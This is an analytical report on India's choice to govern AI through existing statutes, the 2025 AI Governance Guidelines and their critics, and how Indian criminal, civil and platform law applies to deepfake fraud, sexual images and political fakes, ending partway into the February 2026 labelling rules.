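# India's choice to govern AI through existing laws instead of a separate AI act

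## What the 2025 guidelines say and the laws they rely on

India has no statute written for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy, and its main policy statement is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (the Guidelines), released on 5 November 2025. In the Guidelines, an expert committee advised the government to govern AI through existing laws, amend those laws where they fell short, and put off a separate AI law. The government's position has since shifted. On 23 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). On 6 December the promised consultation paper was still late, as the Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

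### Statutes, rules, directions and advice

Four kinds of official text matter here. They differ in who writes them and in what happens to a person who ignores them.

A statute is an Act of Parliament or of a state legislature. It can create crimes, give injured people a right to compensation, set up a regulator, and empower a ministry to make detailed rules. Those rules bind everyone to whom they apply, but a court can strike them down if they go further than the statute permits. The 2021 rules on online platforms (the IT Rules) matter most for AI. The government made them under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), as the Global Network Initiative explains in *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*. To make platforms label AI-generated content, the government amended these rules and did not need a new Act. The amendment took effect on 20 February 2026, according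 to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

Directions come from a regulator or agency and bind the organisations under its authority. In 2022, CERT-In, the national agency for computer emergencies, used the IT Act to order organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. Guidelines and advisories rank lowest. They set out what the government would like people to do, but ignoring one does not by itself break the law.

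A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is binding. The IT Rules are binding even though their full name includes the words "Intermediary Guidelines", while the Guidelines of November 2025 are not. Non-binding advice can also gain some force indirectly. An online platform keeps its protection from liability for users' content only if it exercises due diligence, so its lawyers will read an official note on due diligence fairly carefully. The Global Network Initiative objects in *GNI Raises Concerns Over India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that further draft amendments would widen the government's influence over platforms through such non-binding texts.

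### The laws the committee had in mind

An annexure to the Guidelines lists the laws that the committee thought relevant, starting with the IT Act. Section 66D of that Act makes it an offence to cheat by impersonating someone with the help of a computer, which would cover a fraudster using a cloned voice. Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for other people's content if it meets certain conditions, a protection known as safe harbour. An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for others or provides a service with respect to those records.

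The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) governs digital personal data. Its duties fall on the "data fiduciary", the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. The committee summed these up as consent, purpose limitation (using data only for the stated purpose) and data minimisation (collecting no more than that purpose needs). A Data Protection Board investigates breaches. The committee counted the Act as existing law, although nobody could yet enforce it. Parliament had passed it in August 2023, but the government had not yet issued the rules that would bring it into force, as an editorial in Mint, *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025), pointed out two days after the Guidelines appeared. The government has since notified the rules for phased implementation, according to NewsClick's *DPDP Rules*.

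The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 (BNS) is India's criminal code. The committee pointed to its ordinary offences of cheating by personation (section 319), forgery (section 336), selling or circulating obscene material (sections 294 and 296) and defamation (section 356). The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 covers unfair trade practices, misleading advertisements and deficient services, so it can apply to a company that exaggerates what its AI product does. Under that Act, the Central Consumer Protection Authority can order corrective advertising or impose penalties.

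Sectoral regulators can also impose binding requirements on the firms they supervise. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises banking, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) securities markets, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority insurance. The RBI's cybersecurity framework for banks and SEBI's for market institutions already extend to AI systems in those firms. But the annexure mixes such requirements with material that has much less legal force. Its heading refers to "current laws", but the list includes a report by an RBI committee, a SEBI consultation paper, ethical guidelines from the Indian Council of Medical Research and a voluntary fairness standard for telecoms, so a hurried reader could mistake all of it for law.

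### How the Guidelines came about

The government set up an advisory group on AI in 2023 under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, a subcommittee followed on 9 November that year to find gaps in the law and propose a framework.

Before the subcommittee reported, MeitY tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory telling platforms to get its "explicit permission" before deploying "under-tested and unreliable" AI models for Indian users (Nachiappan, *India's Nimble AI Approach*, 2024). Experts objected that the requirement would stifle start-ups and that words such as "untested" were undefined, and the minister's later comments left people unsure to whom the advisory applied, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission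 and status-report requirements but kept the link to platforms' due diligence duties. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, attributes the change, presumably, to industry concerns.

Nachiappan takes the episode as a sign of nimbleness, but it is at least as plausible that the ministry tried to license a technology by circular and found that it could not. The 2025 committee took the opposite approach, telling regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions unless they thought them necessary.

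The subcommittee's draft, released on 6 January 2025, called for ministries to coordinate their work on AI and relied on voluntary commitments. *India's AI governance guidelines report*, a review in Tech Policy Press, found that the draft contained several distinct regulatory approaches that might be hard to reconcile. The consultation closed on 27 February and drew more than 2,500 submissions, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI programme. That figure includes government bodies, companies and universities as well as members of the public, at least 650 of whom sent recommendations, as MeitY official Abhishek Singh said at the launch (News Arena, *AI governance guidelines focus on innovation*, 2025). One submission, Internet Governance Project's *India's report on AI governance guidelines development* (2025), argued that machine learning has been in use for thirty years and that many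 worries about AI apply to digital technology in general. If so, older laws on digital technology are more likely to suit AI.

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review the responses, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma had all sat on the earlier subcommittee, so some of the people reviewing the comments had helped write the draft. The other members were mostly officials, along with a law-firm partner, a policy researcher and a Microsoft researcher, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), the government's launch release. Sood unveiled the guidelines on 5 November, a few months before India was to host an international AI summit.

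### The argument for using existing law

The committee began from seven principles, or *sutras*, which it adapted from an August 2025 report by an RBI committee on AI in finance. The principles are trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

The committee reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that its harms depend on how people use it. It argued that the state should therefore govern AI's applications, through the regulator for each field, rather than the underlying technology. It also argued that many harmful applications are already unlawful. For example, cheating someone by impersonation is a crime whether or not the face is synthetic. The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", but limited this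 conclusion to "this stage" and to "the current assessment of risks".

The committee said existing laws would work only with predictable and timely enforcement. To help, it wanted the government to publish a master circular, a single document for firms setting out which laws apply to AI. It also said the government should seek targeted amendments to laws that fit AI badly, and firms should adopt voluntary measures where binding rules would be premature. Regulators might later turn some of these measures into requirements.

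The committee wrote only that existing laws could address "many of the risks", which is a narrower claim than the one people usually repeat. Its phrase "can be addressed" refers to what the statutes cover and leaves open whether police, regulators and courts will use them.

The committee concluded that no separate law was needed on the current assessment of risks, but it did so before it had much of the evidence. It also said that India had to start collecting empirical data on the harms AI causes, through a proposed national database of AI incidents, and called for an "urgent" and comprehensive review of the relevant laws to find the gaps. This order is defensible because the conclusion was provisional, but it makes the follow-up work far more important than it appears.

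### Seven harms and the statutes matched to them

The committee came closest to demonstrating its claim in Annexure 4, a table that pairs seven harms with the laws said to cover them. The committee labelled the table "illustrative". Its contents are summarised below.

| Harm | Laws the committee named |
|---|---|
| An AI-generated video that shows a child in a sexually explicit way | IT Act; BNS; Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 |
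| Unauthorised impersonation with deepfakes | BNS; IT Act |
| Use of a person's data without consent to train AI models | DPDP Act; IT Act |
| Misleading advertisements about how reliable or capable an AI service is | Consumer Protection Act, 2019 |
| AI-generated content that draws on copyrighted works when the author or owner has not agreed | Copyright Act, 1957 |
| Use of AI in algorithmic trading to move securities markets artificially | SEBI Act, 1992; Banking Regulation Act, 1949; SEBI and RBI guidelines |
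| Discrimination in hiring by AI recruitment tools | Code on Wages, 2019; Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016; Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989; Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 |

This demonstration is thin. It names Acts without section numbers. A statute can apply to a harm without covering most of the people who contributed to it, and the demonstration does not establish whether the person who typed the prompt, the developer who built the system, or the deployer who used it in a product or decision would be liable. It also leaves out what a victim would have to prove and where to complain.

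The choice of harms also favors the thesis. Elsewhere, the committee sorted the risks of AI into six groups: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control over AI systems, and threats to national security. The table has no row for the last three. It also has no row for patients injured by faulty diagnostic tools, although the committee named health as a sensitive sector where voluntary measures might not be enough.

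### The gaps the committee admitted

The committee acknowledged that current law is unclear in places. Its main concern was the IT Act, whose definition of an intermediary covers telecom companies, search engines and even cyber cafés. It is uncertain whether the definition also covers a system that generates its own output, and the committee thought many such systems would not qualify for safe harbour. It wanted amendments to clarify how developers, deployers and users fit the existing categories, and it favoured "graded liability", under which responsibility depends on an actor's function, the level of risk and the care taken.

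The committee left open whether developers may train models on publicly available personal data, whether a rule that ties data to a stated purpose can work for AI systems at all, and how far the data protection exception for research extends. Indian copyright law allows certain private and non-commercial uses, including research, but the committee accepted that this "may not cover many types of modern AI training". It left the question to a separate committee that the government's industry department had set up in April 2025, but made clear that it would like an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of work.

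It called harmful deepfakes "a growing menace" and asked for immediate action through an expert committee that would develop standards for telling real content from synthetic. It acknowledged that malicious actors can bypass watermarks, the hidden or visible marks that identify AI-made material.

One gap particular to India concerns the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, which exists to stop parents from learning the sex of a foetus and aborting girls. AI models that read radiology images could reveal the sex, so the committee asked for a review of the Act. It also suspected that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, might require rethinking current approaches to governance.

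The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from the following February, concedes that it is not clear enough how liability should fall on developers, deployers and users, and that people often lack an accessible way to complain.

At least three of the seven rows in Annexure 4, those on deepfakes, personal data and copyright, depend on statutes that the committee itself wanted clarified, reviewed or amended.

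### Voluntary measures and the "techno-legal" idea

The committee had in mind four kinds of voluntary measures, none of which carries a penalty: principles that firms adopt for themselves, technical standards, joint industry pledges, and audits that lead to a certification mark. To encourage firms to adopt them, it suggested that the government offer toolkits and public recognition, steer venture capital towards responsible firms, and admit those firms to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity. To hold firms accountable, it relied on published transparency reports, on competitors and civil society reporting violations, and on hearings before regulators and parliamentary committees. Firms would also report AI incidents to the national database without fear of penalties. Low-risk uses might need only transparency reports and a complaints channel, while high-risk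 uses in health or finance might need more.

The reasoning is that experience with voluntary measures will show regulators which ones should become binding. The committee was vague about the timing, writing that MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance" in the next nine to twelve months, a period that ended in November 2026. AZB & Partners, in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), took this to mean that a compliance schedule would follow within that time. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, interpreted it in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* as a trial period, after which MeitY would consider mandatory rules only if the voluntary ones had proved inadequate. The wording allows either reading and, because of the word "may", does not commit MeitY to either.

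"Techno-legal" is the committee's term for building a legal requirement into the design of a system. Ordinarily the law requires a company to get consent before it uses someone's data, and a regulator checks afterwards, if at all. In a techno-legal system, the data moves only with a digital token that records the consent. India already has a similar system in finance, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture. The committee discussed adapting it to the training of AI models, which would make the use of personal data in training easier to audit. But the committee acknowledged that privacy-enhancing technology can make a model perform worse, and that the architecture has only a limited role once training is over. For example, a consent token will not stop a hiring tool from discriminating. The committee therefore asked for bias audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific regulation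 as well.

Sharma, a committee member who advocated the idea, co-founded iSPIRT, a technology think tank whose explainer on techno-legal regulation the document cites. The Internet Freedom Foundation replied in The Wire that such tools are not neutral, since their designers build in assumptions about authority and traceability, and that tying them to Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, could deepen surveillance and exclusion. This criticism seems right but incomplete. A system that enforces a rule automatically also enforces any mistakes in it, and the people it shuts out still need someone to appeal to.

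### The action plan

The action plan sorts the work into short, medium and long term, without putting a year on any of them.

In the short term, the government was to set up an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, with an expert committee to advise it. The government was also to develop a risk classification suited to India, analyse gaps in the law, suggest amendments and publish the master circular. Other short-term plans included "clear liability regimes", the adoption of voluntary frameworks, groundwork for the incident database and for handling complaints, wider access to data and computing power, public training, and tools for tasks such as detecting deepfakes.

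The medium-term plan includes common standards, a working incident database, pilot sandboxes in high-risk fields, closer links between AI and public digital systems such as Aadhaar, and amendments to laws. The order is a little odd, because it is hard to see how anyone could settle liability in the short term if the IT Act, which the committee thought unclear on liability, would not be amended until the medium term.

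The long-term items are mostly monitoring, forecasting and diplomacy, but one is "Adopt new laws to account for emerging risks and capabilities." The committee's list therefore included new legislation from the start.

### Reasons given, and the first objections

S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and most senior civil servant, said at the launch that if innovation comes first, "regulation is not the priority today", but that the government "will not be found wanting" if legislation is needed (Aryan, *Centre's primary focus is to ensure AI innovation*, 2025; News Arena). Krishnan also described a two-part strategy of consulting widely and strengthening existing laws, according to another note by AZB & Partners, *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* (2025). Ravindran said the committee avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want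 people to see the document as something that "throttles AI adoption".

The committee's reasons were partly economic. It expected India to gain most from spreading AI widely through farming, health, education and finance, and it feared burdening a young industry. It also wanted the freedom to adjust as risks emerged. Amlan Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the journalist Murali Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, that India's approach leaves developers more freedom to innovate than the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules by category of risk. Yash Shah, who runs a software company, told Krishnan that a Bengaluru start-up, for example, could launch an AI tool for credit decisions faster than it could in Europe. This is a strange example, because lending is one of the fields in which an Indian regulator already imposes requirements.

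On 19 December 2025, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, repeated the government's position in the upper house of Parliament. He said that India did not need a new AI law across sectors at this stage, and that the Guidelines created no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The official account of his answer is the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Its title cannot be right, because the Guidelines are non-binding and so cannot allow or forbid anything. Only a statute, a rule or a regulator's direction can restrain a high-risk system in India.

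Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, made much the same point to Murali Krishnan, saying that firms face no consequences for disregarding the Guidelines and that India needs a dedicated law. Taken alone, the objection is weaker than it seems, because the committee intended existing law, rather than its own advice, to bind firms. The objection does have force where no existing law applies and only a voluntary measure remains.

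The government's own use of AI may be the clearest case. The Internet Freedom Foundation complained in The Wire that the committee had proposed no special duties for the state: no public register of the algorithms that police and welfare offices use, no right to deal with a human when seeking an essential service, and no tribunal for people harmed by an algorithm. It wanted the whole framework to rest on the constitutional rights to equality, free expression and privacy. Consumer law and market regulation, on which the committee relied for so much else, do little to constrain a police force. The foundation also attacked "innovation over restraint" as a presumption in favour of deployment. The principle is worded as a tie-breaker, to be applied with "all other things being equal", but it can still decide a great deal because a regulator facing a new system seldom knows whether other things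 are equal.

Urvashi Aneja, who directs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told Murali Krishnan that the committee had taken a narrow view of risk and was silent on lost jobs, psychological and environmental harm, and market concentration. The claim of silence is overstated, because the document has a passage on how recommendation engines affect children's mental development and a line about market concentration, and it lists labour as a research topic for the government's AI Safety Institute. Her criticism is still partly right, since none of these mentions leads to a legal proposal.

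There is some evidence on whether firms will regulate themselves. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, cites a 2024 assessment of the voluntary pledges that AI companies had made to the White House. It found more testing and watermarking, but little progress on consumer protection or on the use of personal data without consent. Malhotra argues that voluntary measures could work in India only under certain conditions, among them a competitive market, independent audits, mandatory incident reporting and real redress for victims. Competition is already in doubt, since a study by India's competition authority found a handful of large companies dominant at several levels of the AI industry. One of the committee's recommendations is to "mandate" complaints procedures, contrary to Malhotra's claim that it left redress entirely to deployers. However,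 the committee did not say what remedy a complainant could expect.

In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Amber Sinha (2025) wrote that the committee had identified weak enforcement as the main problem with existing law but offered little beyond homilies about it. The rest of the committee's argument depends on enforcement. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the committee did recommend the master circular and training for police, cybercrime units and prosecutors, though it set no date for either.

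## Prosecuting and suing the people who make deepfakes

The committee's table of harms matches deepfake impersonation to the BNS and the IT Act but does not name sections. Whether these laws cover a particular deepfake depends on the sections, because a prosecutor has to prove every element of a specific offence. Three examples make a reasonable test of that coverage: a cloned voice used to obtain money by fraud, a sexual image of an adult made without their consent, and a false video of a politician.

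The table lists the main offences, with wording and penalties from the *Information Technology Act 2000* (2000) and the Gazette of India's *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023* (2023). The BNS replaced the Indian Penal Code on 1 July 2024, according to India Code's *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* (2023), so the old code still governs fakes made before that date.

| Section | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum penalty on first conviction |
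|---|---|---|
| IT Act, 66C | Fraudulent or dishonest use of another person's electronic signature, password or other "unique identification feature" | 3 years and a fine of Rs 100,000 |
| IT Act, 66D | Cheating by personation, using a computer or communication device | 3 years and Rs 100,000 |
| IT Act, 66E | Knowingly or intentionally capturing, publishing or transmitting an image of a person's private area, without consent and in circumstances that violate privacy | 3 years, Rs 200,000, or both |
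| IT Act, 67 | Publishing or transmitting obscene material electronically | 3 years and Rs 500,000 |
| IT Act, 67A | Publishing or transmitting material that contains a sexually explicit act or conduct | 5 years and Rs 1,000,000 |
| BNS, 318(4) | Cheating that dishonestly induces someone to hand over property | 7 years and a fine |
| BNS, 319 | Cheating by pretending to be someone else | 5 years, a fine, or both |
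| BNS, 336 | Making a false document or electronic record with intent to injure, defraud or obtain property | 2 years, a fine, or both; with a fine, 7 years if meant for cheating or 3 if meant to harm a reputation |
| BNS, 294 | Selling, distributing or circulating obscene material, or making or possessing it for those purposes | 2 years and Rs 5,000 |
| BNS, 356 | Making or publishing an imputation about a person, with intent, knowledge or reason to believe that it will harm their reputation | 2 years, a fine, both, or community service |

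Law-firm summaries are a poor substitute for the text of the Information Technology Act. For example, AK & Partners' *India's AI Governance Regime* (2026) gives the penalty under sections 66C and 66D as prison "and/or" a fine, although the Act prescribes both. The summary also lists a prison term for section 43, which provides only for compensation.

### A cloned voice used to obtain money

Suppose a caller imitates a woman's son, tells her the police have arrested him, and persuades her to transfer Rs 50,000. Section 66D requires cheating, as defined in section 318 of the BNS. A person cheats by deceiving someone and either dishonestly inducing them to part with property or intentionally inducing them to act in a way they otherwise wouldn't, where the act harms or is likely to harm their body, mind, reputation or property. The caller's conduct fits this definition because the woman believed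 the voice and transferred the money.

Personation is just as easy to show, because Section 319 applies whether the person imitated is "real or imaginary". A fraudster who used AI to invent a police officer would commit the same offence as one who imitated a real officer.

Section 66C is less certain to apply. A voice might be a "unique identification feature", but the phrase follows electronic signatures and passwords, which people use to prove their identity to a system. A voice is quite like a password when it unlocks a telephone banking account, but less so when it convinces a relative. Prosecutors hardly need to settle this, because section 66D already covers the call.

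Section 66D, the offence written for computers, carries three years, compared with five for ordinary cheating by personation and seven for cheating someone out of property. A prosecutor who wants a long sentence would therefore charge the fraudster under the general criminal code. Gangs can also be charged under section 111 of the BNS, on organised crime, which lists cybercrime and carries five years to life. But the prosecutor must show a continuing course of crime, with more than one charge sheet before a court in the previous ten years, so the section cannot be used against a new gang.

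The committee's argument is strongest here because none of these offences depends on how the fraudster produced the voice. The IT Act also covers people abroad if the offence involves a computer in India, although the caller may still be hard to find.

### A sexual image of an adult

Parliament wrote Section 66E with hidden cameras in mind, though it looks like the natural charge for a fake nude. The Act defines "capture" as to "videotape, photograph, film or record by any means", and a person who asks an AI tool to undress someone in a photograph does not record anything.

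The prosecutor's better argument is that publishing and transmitting are separate ways to commit the offence, so a person who shares the image need not have captured it. The definition of privacy also helps, because it covers circumstances in which a person can reasonably expect that their private area will not be visible to the public, and anyone who posts a clothed photograph expects that. But the image must show the private area "of any person", and a generated nude combines the victim's face with a body that belongs to no real person. A court could treat the composite as an image of her, but criminal courts generally read offences narrowly, and a defence lawyer would have a respectable argument. AK & Partners list AI-made private images as an example of section 66E without mentioning this problem.

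Sections 67 and 67A apply to anyone who publishes or transmits the material, and neither requires it to show a real body. Section 67 requires the material to be obscene, which roughly means that it is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest or tends to corrupt its likely viewers. Section 67A carries a heavier sentence and, unlike the three-year offences, gives no automatic right to bail. However, it requires a sexually explicit "act or conduct", which a still picture of a naked person standing in a room may not contain.

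Neither section mentions consent. Obscenity law protects the viewer's morals and gives little weight to the person in the picture. A couple who publish an explicit film of themselves can commit the same offence as a man who fabricates one of a colleague, while a humiliating but sexually mild fake may not be an offence under either section.

Section 294 of the BNS, the general obscenity offence, now mentions content in electronic form, but this may add little. In *Sharat Babu Digumarti v. Government of NCT of Delhi* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the IT Act's obscenity provisions displaced the equivalent Penal Code offence for electronic material. Parliament may have meant the new wording to change that, but a careful prosecutor would still rely on section 67 of the IT Act.

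Two offences might apply, though both protect only women. Voyeurism, under section 77, requires someone to watch a real private act or capture an image of it. Section 79 is more promising. It sets a prison term of up to three years for anyone who, intending to insult a woman's modesty, exhibits an object for her to see or "intrudes upon the privacy of such woman".

Indian law covers threats to release deepfakes better than it covers the images themselves. A person who obtains money by threatening to release a fake commits extortion, which carries up to seven years in prison. Criminal intimidation also carries up to seven years when the threat is to "impute unchastity to a woman". That wording dates from the Victorian era, but it probably describes much of what blackmailers do with deepfakes.

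Nearly all these offences require someone to share the image or threaten to share it. A man who makes a sexual fake of a colleague and keeps it on his phone probably commits none of them.

### A false video of a politician

If a video posted a week before polling falsely shows a candidate accepting a bribe, Section 66D is a poor fit. The video deceives voters, but they hand over no property. The broader part of the definition of cheating requires harm to the person deceived, and here the harm falls mainly on the candidate.

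The offence of forgery may not cover fake hidden-camera footage, one of the most damaging kinds of deepfake, even though forgery sounds like the offence best suited to deepfakes. The relevant part of section 335 defines a false electronic record as one made dishonestly or fraudulently so that people believe it was made by, or on the authority of, someone who did not make it. A fake campaign message that appears to come from a candidate's own office meets that test. Fake hidden-camera footage of the candidate does not obviously meet it, because viewers assume that somebody else filmed it.

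Defamation fits much better. One of the BNS's examples of defamation is a drawing of Z running away with B's watch, and a fabricated video does the same thing more convincingly. But police cannot investigate defamation on their own initiative, so the politician must complain to a magistrate. The exceptions for good-faith opinion on public conduct also rightly leave room for satire.

Section 175 makes it an offence to publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, without believing it to be true, with the intent to affect an election result. The only penalty is a fine. "Candidate" means someone already nominated, so the section does not cover a fake released before nomination. Section 353 allows up to three years in prison if the video stirs hatred between religious or caste groups, but a bribery video would not normally do that.

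The IT Act once had a provision that covered deepfakes more closely. Section 66A punished electronic messages sent to deceive or mislead the recipient about their origin. It also punished "grossly offensive" messages, and police used it against people who had merely criticised politicians. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) as an unconstitutional restriction on speech, so the court deliberately created part of the gap in the law on political fakes.

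### Sexual images of children

The law is much stronger when the image shows a child. Section 67B of the IT Act applies to anyone who "creates text or digital images" depicting children in an obscene, indecent or sexually explicit manner, or who collects, seeks, browses, downloads or distributes such material. The maximum penalty for a first conviction is five years in prison and a fine of Rs 1,000,000, and the maximum prison term rises to seven years for later convictions. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone photographed a child or that the maker shared the result.

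Since a 2019 amendment, the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, 2012 has defined child pornography to include computer-generated images indistinguishable from an actual child, and images created or altered so that they appear to depict one. Under Section 15, storing such material in order to distribute it is punishable by up to three years in prison, and storing it for commercial purposes by three to five. Prosecutors could also argue that putting a real child's photograph into an image generator amounts to using a child for pornographic purposes, which carries at least five years.

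It is somewhat unclear whether section 67B covers a wholly invented child, because it defines children as persons under 18. The words "appear to depict" in the 2012 Act largely resolve that doubt.

Parliament added sections 66E and 67B to the IT Act in the same set of amendments, in force from October 2009. The amendments covered the creation of images of children, but only the capture, publication and transmission of images of adults. The weaker protection for adults therefore comes from the drafting. India did not need an AI law to deal with synthetic images of children, but Parliament did have to include the creation of images in the IT Act.

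### Court orders protecting a name, face and voice

A victim can also sue. No Indian statute gives people a general right in their own face or voice, so the High Courts have derived what lawyers call personality rights from the constitutional right to privacy, the rule against trading on another's reputation, and performers' rights in copyright law.

In May 2025, in *Ankur Warikoo v. John Doe*, the Delhi High Court granted an injunction against unknown fraudsters who had used the likeness of Ankur Warikoo, a finance educator, in fake videos recommending shares. It also ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to take the videos down. Warikoo did not have to identify the fraudsters first, which is the main practical advantage of a civil suit over a prosecution.

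The same court's order of 9 September 2025 in *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan v. Aishwaryaworld.com* was broader. The actor complained of unauthorised merchandise, a website posing as official, and fabricated intimate images. The court barred the websites, sellers and unidentified defendants from using her name, image or likeness, including through AI. It also gave Google 72 hours from notice to disable the links she had listed, and told the government to have them blocked.

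Later that month the Bombay High Court granted interim relief to the singer Asha Bhosle in *Asha Bhosle v. Mayk Inc.* The defendants included AI companies that offered versions of her voice and online marketplaces that carried goods with her image. The court took the preliminary view that offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights.

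These orders are quick and flexible, and the judges did not have to decide whether anyone had captured an image or cheated a victim. But they are interim orders, made before a full trial, and they stop the material without compensating the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs are famous people whose personas have commercial value and who can afford to defend them. A student whose classmates circulate a fake nude has the same right to privacy, but her persona has no commercial value for a judge to protect, and she probably can't afford a High Court suit. The IT Act also offers her little compensation, since section 43 covers damage to computers and data.

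### What is known about enforcement

Nobody has published a reliable count of deepfake prosecutions or convictions in India. The National Crime Records Bureau recorded 86,420 cybercrime cases of all kinds in 2023, about 31% more than in 2022, with fraud the motive in roughly 69%. It sorts cases by section of law and by motive, so it counts cloned-voice fraud together with other fraud. In the same year the national cybercrime portal received about 1.6 million complaints, about 18 for every case the police registered. The comparison is rough because one case can cover several complaints and some victims go straight to a police station, but most complaints evidently never became criminal cases.

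The government instead reports figures on research projects and workshops. On 30 July 2026 Jitin Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that the government had approved 13 AI projects on deepfake detection and held 6,650 cybersecurity workshops for more than 1.137 million people, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). The projects include Saakshya, a detection system from two of the Indian Institutes of Technology, and work at a third on detecting fake voices in real time. Police officers attended the workshops alongside students, teachers and the general public. This work is useful, but attendance at an awareness session is a very weak measure of whether a police station can trace an anonymous account.

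Under section 78 of the IT Act, only officers of at least inspector rank may investigate offences under the Act, so most junior officers cannot lead these cases. Section 199 of the BNS makes it a crime, punishable by at least six months in prison, for an officer to refuse to record a complaint of certain offences against women. Those offences include sections 77 and 79 of the BNS but none under the IT Act. A woman reporting a sexual fake therefore has good reason to mention section 79, though few victims are likely to know that.

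### Whether India needs a deepfake offence

Several politicians want a law specifically on deepfakes. Shrikant Shinde, an MP from the Shiv Sena party, introduced a Regulation of Deepfake Bill in December 2025 that would require the consent of the person depicted. Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026) reported that an MP from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party planned another bill in August 2026, with penalties for misusing deepfakes. Both are private members' bills, which the government does not sponsor. Parliament has not passed such a bill since 1970, so they mainly serve to put pressure on ministers.

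A parliamentary committee also backed stronger rules that month, according to The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026). The committee welcomed MeitY's amendments on labelling and platform responsibility and wanted the government to examine licensing for people who create AI content. Licensing is a poor idea for this problem because fraudsters and blackmailers will not apply for a licence, and MeitY has already had to withdraw one permission scheme for AI.

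The government usually replies that it has already acted. In an official statement on 6 August 2026, it pointed to the strengthened IT Rules and shorter deadlines for removing unlawful content, as IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported. Those rules mostly bind platforms. They may get a fake removed faster, but they do not settle whether the person who made it committed a crime.

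A better argument against a new offence is that fraud, extortion and defamation are already crimes, and adding "by deepfake" to each would give prosecutors another charge without helping them find a suspect. This seems plainly right for cloned voices. If police register only a small fraction of complaints now, creating more offences will not make them register more.

The case for relying on existing laws is much less convincing for sexual images of adults. The offence should centre on the victim's lack of consent, but consent currently matters only in section 66E, the section least suited to generated images. Parliament could fix most of this with a short amendment extending that section to images created or altered to appear to show a real person's private area, and making it an offence to create them without consent. The 2012 Act provides a model for the wording. This is the kind of targeted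 amendment the committee recommended, and it would not require a separate AI law.

Prosecuting people for political deepfakes requires more caution. An offence of publishing deceptive synthetic media could easily cover parody, and the police would have to decide what counts as deceptive in the middle of an election. Section 175 is already limited to false statements about a candidate that are made knowingly or recklessly and intended to affect the result. Raising its penalty and extending it to cover false statements about people who have announced that they will stand would be safer than reviving something like section 66A.

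## The February 2026 rules on labelling and removing AI-generated content

On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the IT Rules to require companies that supply AI tools or carry deepfake videos to label AI-generated content, block some of it and remove unlawful material within hours. These were India's first binding duties written specifically for AI. They fall on companies, which are easier to find than a deepfake's often anonymous maker.

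MeitY had published a draft of the rules in October 2025, shortly before it released the Guidelines, so it was already writing binding rules on AI while its committee was arguing for relying on existing law. The two positions are compatible, because the committee also wanted laws amended where they fell short. Counting the new rules as existing law is a stretch, though. MeitY listed them among India's existing legal tools in a summary of the Guidelines dated 15 February 2026, five days before they took effect.

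Companies had ten days to comply, from 10 to 20 February, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Six days after that deadline, MeitY (2026) issued a correction because two passages cited India's code of criminal procedure but not the BNS, which contains the offences.

### What counts as synthetic

Suppose a man uses an online AI tool to make a video in which a real doctor recommends a herbal powder as a cure for diabetes. The doctor has never heard of the powder. The man uploads the video to a large social media platform.

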